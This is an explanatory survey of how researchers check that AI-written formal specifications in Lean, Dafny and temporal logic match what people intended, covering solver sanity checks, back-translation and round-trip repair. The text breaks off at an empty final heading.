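# Checking whether AI-written formal specifications match human intent

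## What it means for a formal specification to match what people intended

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules of meaning, which behaviours of a system are acceptable or what a theorem claims. Engineers and mathematicians write specifications so that software can do the checking. A program verifier looks for a proof that code meets its specification. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. These tools have matured over decades, but *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) observes that programmers mostly regard writing specifications as a burden that delays the release.

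Autoformalization is the translation of natural-language text into a formal language by an AI system, today usually a large language model. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes its use on mathematical statements, rules about the order of events, program contracts and security policies. People no longer have to write the formula themselves, but they have to decide whether a formula they did not write, in a notation they may read poorly, means what they intended.

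### What a type-checker and a proof leave unchecked

Lean accepts a theorem statement only if it type-checks, meaning that every symbol has a definition and every operation applies to objects of the right kind. If someone supplies a proof, Lean checks that too. Neither check compares the formal text with the English sentence the model translated, so a model can drop a hypothesis, change a domain or weaken a conclusion and still produce a statement that compiles. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements, of which 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% passed the paper's test of faithfulness.

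An example from Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, is small enough to check by hand. The sentence is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", where a compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded. Three translations, in words instead of Lean code:

- Version A: if K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K, then some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
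- Version B: the same, without the condition that K is not empty.
- Version C: the hypotheses of version A, with the conclusion that for every y in K, some x in K satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three versions type-check. Version A is the extreme value theorem. Version B is false because the empty set has no point where a function could reach a maximum. Version C is true but worthless, because x can be y. An automatic prover will fail on B, which is useful to know, but it can succeed on both A and C, so its success doesn't help tell them apart.

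*FaithformBench* (2026) gives an extreme example of this with an imaginary translator that turns every valid piece of mathematical reasoning into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1". The output is true exactly when the reasoning is valid, but it keeps none of the reasoning's content.

Program verification has the same problem. A function's contract consists of preconditions, which the caller must meet, and postconditions, which the function must then satisfy. Language models wrote both the code and the contracts for one dataset of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The dataset includes only the pairs that passed verification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that this procedure would also accept a program whose only contract is `ensures true`, a postcondition that any code satisfies.

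Liu and colleagues object to using validity as a hint, that is, keeping whichever candidate formula the code satisfies. They argue that this assumes the code is correct, which is what one wanted to find out. If the code has a bug, it may violate the right formula, and the filter would then discard that formula.

### Two places where meaning goes missing

Between what people have in mind and the formula there is usually a text, and meaning can get lost on either side of it.

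*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) opens its case with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with only the numbers that occurred once. The person who typed the request had one of these in mind, but the wording does not show which, so the information was missing before any translation began. Acar and Goldweber's example, "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", has the same defect, though it is less visible. The standards that the service has to meet determine whether any valid credential is enough or only a signed token that grants permission for payments, but the sentence does not mention those standards.

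The other loss happens in translation. The requirement "Find the shared elements from the given two array" is clumsily worded but simple. GPT-4's Dafny contract for it required that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that no element occur twice. It did not require that every element common to both arrays occur in the result. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], where the answer is 4 and 5, Lahiri found that the contract also admits [4] alone and [5] alone. It also admits the empty list, so a program that always returns the empty list would pass verification. The people who manually reviewed the dataset had labelled this contract strong.

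Liu and colleagues treat the two losses as separate problems. The separation matters for anyone checking a formula, because comparing the formula with its source text can find only the second loss. The two are easy to confuse. Mohammad and Sheikh class Version B as a translation with a missing hypothesis, but it is the literal translation of their English sentence, which does not include the condition that the set must be non-empty. Version B is wrong because mathematicians who use that sentence take the condition for granted.

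Lahiri uses "autoformalization" only for translating a complete source text, and "intent formalization" for trying to recover what a user wants from an inherently incomplete prompt. Other authors use "autoformalization" for both. In either case, the specification has to be judged against the user's intent, because even a perfect translation of a sentence that misstates that intent is the wrong specification.

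### Admitted and intended behaviours

Most papers on the subject aim for "faithful" formulas, but the field lacks a shared, precise account of what makes a formula faithful, as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) points out. The account in Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, is probably the most useful for checking because it needs only two sets.

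One set, A, contains the behaviours that the formula allows. For a function, a behaviour is an input together with an output, and for a machine it is a whole run, including everything that happens over time. The other set, I, is the intent. It contains the behaviours that the people behind the requirement would accept, however badly their text expresses it. A specification is faithful if A = I, too permissive if A contains a behaviour outside I, and too restrictive if I contains a behaviour outside A. A formula can be both too permissive and too restrictive. For instance, if the user in the earlier example wanted [1, 3, 4], a formula that requires [1, 2, 3, 4] is both, because it allows a wrong answer and excludes the right one.

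Dai and colleagues illustrate the two errors with a function that must return the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. One formula from the model Qwen3.6-Flash is too permissive because it accepts −1 for every list, as well as the correct index. Suppose a bug makes a program miss a decrease at the very start of a list. The program returns −1 on [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the correct answer is 1, and verification against this formula doesn't catch the bug. A different formula is too restrictive because it always requires an index at which the list decreases. If a list never decreases, the formula rejects −1, the only correct answer.

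Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" when it is not too permissive and "complete" when it is not too restrictive, but Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

In program verification, a contract that is too restrictive makes the proof fail on correct code, which wastes time but leads someone to investigate. If the contract is too permissive, the proof succeeds on wrong code, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Adding a needless precondition makes a contract look stricter but actually makes it too permissive, because the contract no longer covers some inputs that the function should handle.

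A formula's use determines whether admitting too much or too little is the dangerous error. Acar and Goldweber distinguish a guarantee, which somebody enforces, from an assumption, on which somebody relies. The provider of the payment service enforces the sentence as a guarantee, so the formula must not admit behavior that the sentence rules out. A customer who builds on the service relies on the same sentence as an assumption, so the formula must not rule out behavior that the sentence allows. For example, if the sentence requires only some valid credential, a customer who assumes that every client presents a certificate is counting on protection that may be absent. The provider therefore needs only that A lie inside I, and the customer only that I lie inside A, so neither needs A = I.

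A theorem has no behaviours in the ordinary sense, but it rules out cases. The extreme value theorem, for example, rules out a continuous function that has no maximum on a non-empty compact set K. Adding the hypothesis that K is an interval makes the theorem weaker, because it no longer covers sets such as [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3] and so rules out fewer conceivable cases. As a specification, the weaker theorem is too permissive, because a proof of it establishes less than people asked for. Reviewers can easily miss this, since extra conditions tend to look like extra care. Dropping a hypothesis makes the claim stronger and may make it false, as in version B, in which case no proof will be found.

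The cases have to be conceivable ones, because no possible case violates a theorem that has a proof. In strict logic, any two proved theorems are equivalent, since each follows from the axioms and therefore from the other. This is a problem for some definitions. Mohammad and Sheikh imagine a probability distribution over the formalizations that competent mathematicians would accept, and call a formula ε-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is provably equivalent to one drawn from that distribution. Taken literally, this definition accepts version C, and even "0 = 0", as the extreme value theorem. In practice, their prover's limit of 30 seconds per question presumably stops it from proving such statements equivalent. Zhang and colleagues also test pairs of formulas for equivalence, but they require each proof to use the statement it starts from.

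### Why no algorithm can decide the question

A solver can often check whether two formulas allow the same behaviours, because the rules of the language determine both sets of behaviours. Checking whether a specification is faithful also means comparing two sets, but the intended set exists only in people's minds. Dai and colleagues describe it as "known only to the user", and Lahiri concluded in 2024 that there is "no algorithmic way" of ensuring that a specification matches intent. A better solver would not help, because nobody can give it the intended set as input. This obstacle differs from undecidability in the sense of the halting problem, where the question is exact but no program can answer it for every input.

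The definition also assumes that people have already decided whether each possible case is acceptable, and usually they have not. For example, they may never have considered whether the list must keep its original order once duplicates are removed. In such cases, the formula fixes an answer that they have not yet chosen.

People cannot write out the whole set of behaviors they intend, but they can usually judge a single case, and one case can refute a formula. If the formula allows an output that the person rejects, it is too permissive. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a formula about integer lists covers infinitely many inputs, and any number of correct verdicts leaves the others unchecked. It is therefore useful to ask about distinguishing cases, which are concrete situations that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects. Liu and colleagues give an example for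 the Java method that inserts an element into a list. Two candidate postconditions both seem to match the English sentence clause for clause, and they differ only when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object". The programmer's judgment of that case rules out one of the two candidates.

Other evidence replaces the intended set with something a machine can work on, such as the source text, a collection of tests, a second translation, or a language model's opinion. Each helps only to the extent that it resembles the intent and its mistakes differ from those in the formula. If the translator and the judge misread the same word in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence that the formula is right. Any method has to trust some judgement that a formula captures a sentence, as Acar and Goldweber concede. They propose breaking that judgement into many small ones, each about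 the difference between two candidate formulas.

### A robot arm that must stop

The difficulties are easier to follow on a single requirement, of a kind that a factory might write for a robot that shares a floor with people:

> Whenever a person is within 2 m, the arm must stop within 0.5 s and stay stopped until the operator resets it.

Formalizing the requirement takes a temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses which events come before or after others. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real-valued signals, such as a distance in metres, and time limits, such as half a second. The requirement needs three symbols: `near` for "a person is within 2 m of the arm", `stopped` for "the arm is not moving", and `reset` for "the operator resets the arm". These meanings come from labels that somebody attaches to the symbols, not from the formula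 itself. For this reason, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* argues that a formula can be judged only together with its vocabulary, the intended meaning of each term and the background theory. Linking `near` to an actual sensor reading is a further step, called grounding.

The operators, in words:

- p → q: if p holds, then q holds.
- G p ("always"): p holds at every moment of the run.
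- F[0,0.5] p: p holds at some moment between now and half a second from now.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.
- p W q ("until or forever"): either p U q, or p holds from now on without end.

Four candidate translations follow.

1. G(near → F[0,0.5] stopped)
2. G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped U reset))
3. G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped W reset))
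4. G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W reset)))

All four formulas are well-formed, and a language model could plausibly produce any of them. No two allow the same set of runs of the arm, so at most one can be faithful. It may be that none is, because the sentence doesn't specify where on the arm the 2 m is measured from or whether the operator counts as a person. If a wiring fault meant that `near` could never become true, every run of the arm would satisfy all four formulas, but only vacuously, because the triggering condition could never occur.

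### Validation as the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that AI-written code makes matching specifications to intent a concern for far more people than those who work on robots or proofs about compact sets. Code now appears faster than people can review it, and many developers accept it with little or no review. It looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to spot than those in hand-written code. Existing tools can check code mechanically, but they need a specification to check it against. Language models can now write that too, but then the specification becomes the weak point, and only the user can judge whether it is right. Lahiri therefore calls validating specifications the "central bottleneck". He proposes measuring specification quality automatically, with tests as stand-ins for intent, and asking the user a small number of well-chosen questions.

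The argument needs two premises, that models write useful specifications and that nobody can trust them without checking. For the first, Lahiri cites an experiment in which postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a set of large Java projects, a modest share that includes bugs an established tool had missed. The shared-elements contract supports the second premise, and Dai and colleagues cite a broader result from 2025. Of the Python contracts by GPT-5 that raised no false alarm on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty variant in the test. GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, and newer ones may well write tighter contracts. That would weaken the second premise but not remove the need for checking, because even if a model mistranslated only one specification in a thousand, users couldn't tell which one was wrong unless somebody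 checked.

It is harder to say whether validation is the *central* bottleneck, because the evidence comes mostly from short, self-contained functions and Lahiri names other obstacles. Verifiers have trouble with recursive definitions even on concrete test inputs, and it is unclear what a postcondition for a machine-learning pipeline would be. People working on such pipelines may get stuck before they have a specification to validate.

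Proposals for guaranteed safe AI also depend on the specification matching what people intended. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with a proof that they meet a safety specification, or a bound on the probability that they fail to, relative to a world model, which is a formal description of how the environment behaves. If the specification permits harm that nobody meant to allow, that harm can occur even when the guarantee holds. The researchers acknowledge that specifications without a substantial gap of this kind are difficult to write.

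## First checks for contradictory, empty and trivial specifications

A solver can show that certain formulas could not be what anyone intended, even without information about the intent. For example, no factory wants a stopping rule that every possible run of the arm satisfies, or one that no run satisfies. Six checks can find faults of this kind. They need no reference formula or human reviewer and take little compute, so it makes sense to run them first.

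### Parsing and type-checking

A parser checks whether a text is a formula, and in a typed language such as Lean, a type-checker then checks its types. When either check fails, a program can send the error message back to the language model and ask for another attempt.

This feedback helps models write valid formulas more than correct ones. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tested it by having small open models translate 70 requirements into LTL. With a tool that steered its output towards valid LTL, Mistral-7B wrote valid formulas for 15.7% of the requirements and correct ones for 5.7%. When it also received parser errors, those figures rose to 42.8% and 7.1%. Replacing the parser errors with examples of similar requirements and their formulas raised the share of correct formulas to 38.5%.

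*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Lean. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 textbook problems, first in a single attempt and then with up to three retries after compiler errors. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each translation meant the same as a reference formalization. If a translation did not compile, Opus judged what it would mean once repaired.

| Result | Single attempt | With retries |
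|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Does not compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Does not compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

The drop from 16 errors to 10 is not statistically significant, and two other ways of using the compiler left 11. Retrying fixed 14 of the original 16 errors but created 8 new ones, 3 of them in statements that had been correct the first time. According to Opus, the two remaining errors were in the reference formalizations, not the translations. Retrying still reduced the share of compiled statements that were wrong from 14% to 7%, but the compiler's output doesn't show which ones are wrong.

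### Contradictions, dead triggers and rules that forbid nothing

The next four checks are queries to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. Hall and Eiers run all four in VERIMED, their system for auditing medical-device software requirements (*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, 2026). VERIMED writes most requirements as p → q, where p is the trigger and q is the required response. It also keeps a set of domain constraints, C, which state background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. In every row of the table, a query with no solution indicates a problem.

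| Question | Query | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Can all requirements hold together? | C AND all requirements | A contradiction, in the text or from the translation |
| Can the trigger occur? | C AND p | A vacuous rule |
| Can a system violate the rule? | C AND p AND NOT q | A rule that forbids nothing |
| Does the rule follow from the others? | C AND all other requirements AND p AND NOT q | A duplicate, or a trigger that other rules make impossible |

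For rules about time, such as those for the robot arm, the solver handles the last three queries by looking for a moment in a run when the condition holds. If a solution exists, the solver returns one, such as a state in which a machine breaks the rule. If none exists, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that conflict on their own, so the engineer knows where to look.

A contradiction sometimes exposes a mistranslation. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements, "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", and the solver correctly found a contradiction. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it to mean that no request ever occurs. The solver again found a contradiction, this time because of the mistranslation. Both results depended on the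 third requirement. Without it, a run with no requests satisfies the other two formulas, so the set is consistent and the first requirement is vacuous.

The violability query catches a rule whose trigger can occur but whose required response is always true. For example, `G(near → (stopped OR NOT stopped))` mentions the relevant conditions but forbids nothing. The equivalent in program code is `assert True`, which *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) lists among the useless assertions that models can write. Many other generated assertions in that work hold on correct programs but are too weak to reject faulty variants. These can still pass the violability check, which requires only one conceivable violation.

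Part of a formula can also have no effect even when the whole formula forbids something. If F without a time limit means "at some moment", then `F(near U stopped)` allows the same runs as `F stopped`, so `near` makes no difference. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if it can be altered into a simpler, equivalent one. It proves that these are exactly the specifications that systems can satisfy only vacuously, so a checker can look for them before there is any system to test.

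Not every vacuous rule is a mistake. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, discusses model checking, in which a program tests a model of a system against a temporal formula. It cites studies in which the people doing the verification did not see every vacuity as a problem. For instance, a factory might apply the same rules to all its robots, including a rule about grippers that is vacuous for robots without one.

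### A stopping rule that can never apply

Suppose the factory's rules also contain the sentence "Nobody may be within 2 m of the arm while it is powered", and a model translates it as `G(powered → NOT near)`. The engineers are modelling a working shift during which the arm is always powered, so C contains `G powered`. For the stopping rule, they use formula 4, though any of the four candidates would give the same results:

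- All requirements can hold together, for example in a run in which nobody comes near.
- The trigger can occur, because C alone doesn't rule out `near`.
- A system can violate the stopping rule, because C alone allows a run in which a person comes near and the arm keeps moving.
- The stopping rule follows from the other requirement, because no run that satisfies `G(powered → NOT near)` can violate it.

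Only the last query raises a warning. If a verifier assumes the new rule holds, it will accept any controller, even one with no sensor for people, because the stopping rule never requires the arm to stop. The proof is valid, but the new rule was an instruction to people, who sometimes walk up to a powered arm anyway.

The engineers would get the same redundancy warning if someone had written the stopping rule twice. To check whether the trigger is the cause, they can repeat the trigger query with the other requirements included. The formula `C AND G(powered → NOT near) AND F near` has no solution, so the trigger can never occur.

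Hall and Eiers found this pattern in a published specification for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. The specification has 64 requirements, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated into one set of formulas over 85 shared variables. The set was consistent, all 39 triggers could occur under the domain constraints alone, and each of the 64 requirements was open to violation. The redundancy query flagged two:

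- If the venous pressure falls below its lower limit during start-up, the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the alarm condition never occurs.
- If the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves the permissible range, the machine must switch to bypass mode. Another requirement says that the conductivity must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm.

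Hall and Eiers treat a flag as a reason for review, since the stronger requirement may exclude the condition on purpose. That seems unlikely here. A low-pressure alarm exists because the pressure can fall, regardless of what the document requires elsewhere. In both cases, the formulas probably state a goal for the machine as a fact about it, which mistakes a guarantee for an assumption. *FCP* (2026), a protocol for verifying what language models generate, has separate forms for asserting and assuming each property, which should make this mistake easier to see.

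The specification contains a similar pair of requirements about the fluid's temperature, but the solver did not flag it, probably because the formulas had separate variables for the temperature setting and the measured temperature but only one for conductivity. If so, whether the check finds a problem depends on how the variables are chosen.

### Ambiguity and repair in VERIMED

VERIMED also looks for requirements that a model can interpret in more than one way. Claude translated each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary, and the solver checked each pair of translations for equivalence. The translations disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, one requirement set an air limit for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next set another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so translations differed over which limit applied at exactly 200. The solver returned that flow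 rate, and the model reworded the requirement to remove the ambiguity. VERIMED repeats this process until the translations agree, then shows the user the new wording. The translations eventually agreed for all 12 requirements.

When the translations agree, they share one reading of the requirement, but it may be the wrong one. In the original text, the anticoagulant pump delivers its dose "at the set rate or set volume". The clarified version has "at exactly the set rate", which drops the option of a set volume. In another requirement, the blood pump "cannot be started" after a certain point, and the clarified version adds that it cannot keep running either. Only someone who knows the machine can judge these changes. The reported counts may also be unreliable, because the paper lists 14 distinct translations of the anticoagulant requirement but describes only five samples.

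In this work's test of solver feedback, Claude answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and the solver checked whether each answer followed from the formulas. If it did not, Claude could try again up to five times. Without feedback, 55.4% of the final answers passed. Naming the violated requirements raised this to 80.0%, and adding a concrete counterexample raised it to 98.5%. These percentages measure agreement with the formulas rather than repair of the specifications, so a wrong answer could pass if a formula was wrong.

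VERIMED has a loop that returns the solver's error messages to the model when the specification has a syntax error. The dialysis experiment did not test this loop because the first translation had no syntax errors.

### Statements that are too easy to prove or refute

The sixth check runs an automatic prover on both the statement and its negation. *FaithformBench* does this with a small prover and two attempts, and sorts statements into proved, refuted and inconclusive.

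A refutation is the most useful result when checking a theorem. For example, refuting version B of the extreme value theorem with the empty set shows which hypothesis is missing.

A quick proof is harder to interpret. If the theorem is supposed to be difficult, a quick proof may mean that the translation is trivial, like version C, or that its hypotheses contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. We can test for contradictory hypotheses by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from them alone. But a correct translation can also have a quick proof. Version A does, because Lean's mathematical library already contains the extreme value theorem. We can learn little from an inconclusive result, since the prover may just be too weak.

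For a machine requirement, by contrast, neither the formula nor its negation should be provable. A provable formula rules out no behavior, and no system can satisfy a formula whose negation is provable.

### How many wrong formulas pass

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, tested such a filter on their system, which translates requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, into LTL. A formula passes if it parses, some run satisfies it and some run violates it. The filter passed 86.2% of the system's outputs, but only 27.8% of all outputs were equivalent to the reference formula. If the references are right, about two in three of the formulas that passed were wrong. The paper reports that the filter catches 28.4% of errors, but its pass rate implies only about 19%.

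The translator was a small model with 3 billion parameters, so a current frontier model would probably make fewer errors. It might also make fewer of the crude errors that the filter can catch, and the filter would then catch a smaller share. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that passed the filter. In 41 of them, the model had misplaced the scope of an operator, and in 28 it had confused similar temporal operators, such as U and W. Formulas 2 and 3 for the robot arm differ only in whether they use U or W.

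Hall and Eiers put a plausible defect, such as a changed threshold or the opposite action, into each of the dialysis specification's 64 requirements in turn. The consistency check caught none of these defects, because all 64 altered specifications were still consistent. VERIMED detected 63 of them, but only by comparing the altered formula with the original, and someone checking a new translation has no original to compare against.

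All four candidate formulas for the robot arm pass all six checks. They are well-formed, and a run in which nobody comes near satisfies all of them. A person can come near, and a run in which the arm then keeps moving and nobody resets it violates all four. The specification has no other requirement that could imply them, and a prover can neither prove nor refute them. Yet formula 1 lets the arm restart a moment after it stops, with the person still beside it.

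VERIMED's encoding describes single states of a machine, not their order in time, so Hall and Eiers had to approximate requirements such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". All four formulas for the arm would become `near → stopped` in this encoding, so VERIMED could not distinguish them.

A more demanding check, realizability, would reject formula 2. It tests whether a controller can satisfy a formula whatever the people around it do. Formula 2 requires the operator to reset the arm at some point, and no controller can make the operator do that. Formula 1 still passes, because a controller can stop the arm for a moment.

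## Translating the specification back into natural language

Back-translation translates a formula into natural language, usually with a language model, so that someone can compare it with the original text. None of the checks so far makes this comparison. People who know what the text should mean often cannot read the formula, but they can read a translation of it. For example, an engineer who has never seen temporal logic can still notice if a description of the stopping rule leaves out the reset.

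The method assumes that models read formulas better than they write them. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found early support for this in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, using Codex, an OpenAI model for code. They gave it 38 statements written for the Isabelle proof assistant, and 29 of its English translations (76%) were more or less correct. In a separate experiment in the other direction, only 25% of its formalizations were. Current models do both much better, but any translation mistakes complicate the check. If the back-translation differs from the original English, either the formula or the back-translation may be wrong, and the difference alone doesn't show which.

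### Who translates and who compares

A person, a language model or a rule-based program can do the translating. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes the rule-based kind, in which a set of rules covers the entire formal language and a well-defined part of ordinary mathematical language. The program translates each construct in a fixed way, so it shouldn't omit or invent clauses. Critics find the output rigid and unnatural. Most recent systems instead use a language model, which writes more readable English but may omit or invent clauses.

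*Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) converts the original text and the back-translation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and accepts the formula if the two lists are similar enough. This takes little compute, but a missing "not" or a changed number may barely change the similarity score. *FMC* (2025), a project that formalizes competition problems, instead uses the model DeepSeek-R1 to compare the texts. The model is prompted to check both the conditions and the goal, because some formalizations contain every element of the problem but confuse what is given with what is to be proved.

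For program assertions, Liu and colleagues compare the original with the back-translation clause by clause. The formula may have dropped a requirement if a clause of the original has no counterpart in the back-translation, or added one if a clause of the back-translation has no counterpart in the original.

### Keeping the requirement from the translator

The translator should not see the original text. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, explain that a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. It may then report what it expected to find. Instructions to ignore the requirement are unreliable, so their tool, claimcheck, splits the work between two models:

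1. The first model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, receives the formal statement and the definitions needed to read it. It describes in English what the statement guarantees.
2. The second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives that description and the requirement, but not the formal statement. It confirms or disputes that they express the same guarantee, and names any discrepancy.

One of their examples is a Dafny method that should remove the front element of an array. Its contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, the array without its last element. The contract looks right at a glance, and verification succeeds because code can satisfy it. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged that the requirement was to remove the first element. A related tool, documented on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, has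 a third verdict, "gap", for an English requirement with no corresponding formal clause.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, another proof assistant. They, or the builders of earlier benchmarks, made the faulty pairs by altering one side, for example by negating a theorem or by restricting a function that swaps two integers to inputs where the first is 0. A model could score well on such pairs just by detecting which text looks edited, so nearly a third of the pairs contain an edit that doesn't change the meaning, such as merging two postconditions into one.

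The score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the method confirmed and the percentage of faulty pairs that it disputed.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares requirement and formal statement | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
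| claimcheck, second model also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's prompts contain the same list. Most of claimcheck's advantage over it comes from raising fewer false alarms, although it still disputed between 8% and 22% of the faithful pairs, depending on the language. In Lean it caught fewer faults, 88.4% against 95.9%. Fewer false alarms don't make up for that in a safety specification, where a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm. When the second model was shown the formal statement, it raised more false alarms and, judging by the averages, caught slightly more faults in the three theorem languages.

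Another experiment supports hiding the requirement from the translator. When the translator could see it, the share of faulty pairs that the second model disputed fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the second model confirmed at least as many of the faithful pairs. This would be expected if the translator partly repeated the requirement instead of describing the formula.

Whether back-translation helps a strong judge is less clear. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single comparison and no list. With the list, its score was within a point of its claimcheck score in every language. The much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher with claimcheck than with a single comparison and no list. Both results come from the version in which the second model also sees the formal statement, so the fully blind version might still help a strong judge.

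The benchmark's faults are also easier to detect than many real ones. Plain negations make up 92% of the faulty pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a model rarely formalizes a requirement as its exact negation. Amster and colleagues cite a less favourable result from *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which used model-written Lean statements labelled by hand. Comparing back-translations scored 0.65 and comparing the formal statement directly scored 0.85 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The model was DeepSeek-V3, which is now old, but these errors were probably closer to those a checker will encounter in practice.

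Prospective users may first see a more favorable result in the tool's documentation, on Socket's *claimcheck* page. It reports 96.3% accuracy for the two-model design and 86.1% when one model does both steps. That test had 36 pairs, of which only 8 were faulty, so a checker that confirmed every pair would have scored 78%.

### The round trip through Texas law

claimcheck ends with a model's opinion about two English texts. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, end with a solver's verdict on two formulas, which they get by formalizing the back-translation as well. Their procedure has six steps:

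1. *Formalize.* A model translates a legal rule into a first formula. It has to use a fixed vocabulary for the field, with symbols for such things as a vehicle's speed at a given time.
2. *Back-translate.* In a separate call, with no memory of the first, the model translates the formula into English.
3. *Re-formalize.* A third call translates this English into a second formula.
4. *Compare.* The SMT solver Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.
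5. *Diagnose.* If Z3 doesn't establish equivalence, a model examines the rule, the back-translation and both formulas, and names the first translation that lost the meaning.
6. *Repair.* A model redoes that translation with an explanation of the error in its prompt. The later translations run again, and Z3 compares the new pair. Each rule gets at most three rounds of repair.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, covering matters such as overtaking and signalling, and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, on hunting and fishing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each ran the whole procedure. To test whether diagnosis helps, the researchers also tried redoing a randomly chosen translation and starting again from the original rule. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent.

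| Rules and model | No repair | Random translation | Start again | Diagnosed translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT, which attributed the failure to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. Much of this came from the prompt's instruction to examine the translations in order and stop at the first failure. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction and had GPT diagnose the initial failures again, the share fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did everything else, equivalence reached 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.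 However, the table's difference between Claude's diagnosed repairs and starting again is not stable for the wildlife rules. In two repeat runs, the diagnosed repairs did no better on average.

Equivalence shows only that the two formulas agree with each other, so Amrollahi and colleagues separately compared each original rule with its back-translation. They used a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and counted the meaning as having drifted if the model classed the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. Across all runs with repair, they counted drift in 16.2% of the rules whose formulas agreed and 28.7% of the others. These figures pool 14 runs over the same rules, so they provide less evidence than 1,585 independent verdicts would. Before any repair, the shares were 15.1% and 24.1%.

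Neither share is an error rate, because the classifier is unreliable on legal text and Amrollahi and colleagues did not count a back-translation as drifted when it was only stricter or weaker than the rule. They excluded these cases because the back-translations were wordier than the statutes, which made the classifier call them stricter even when the formula was right. But dropping a condition often makes a rule stricter or weaker, so the measure may miss dropped conditions.

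One author also judged 25 formulas from Claude's runs without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 whose round trip had succeeded, 13 were faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 whose round trip had failed. The four unfaithful formulas each had one detail wrong. With so few formulas, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five. The 8 faithful formulas in the failed group are more informative than this gap, because they suggest that many disagreements are false alarms caused by the later translations.

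### Repairing until the formulas agree

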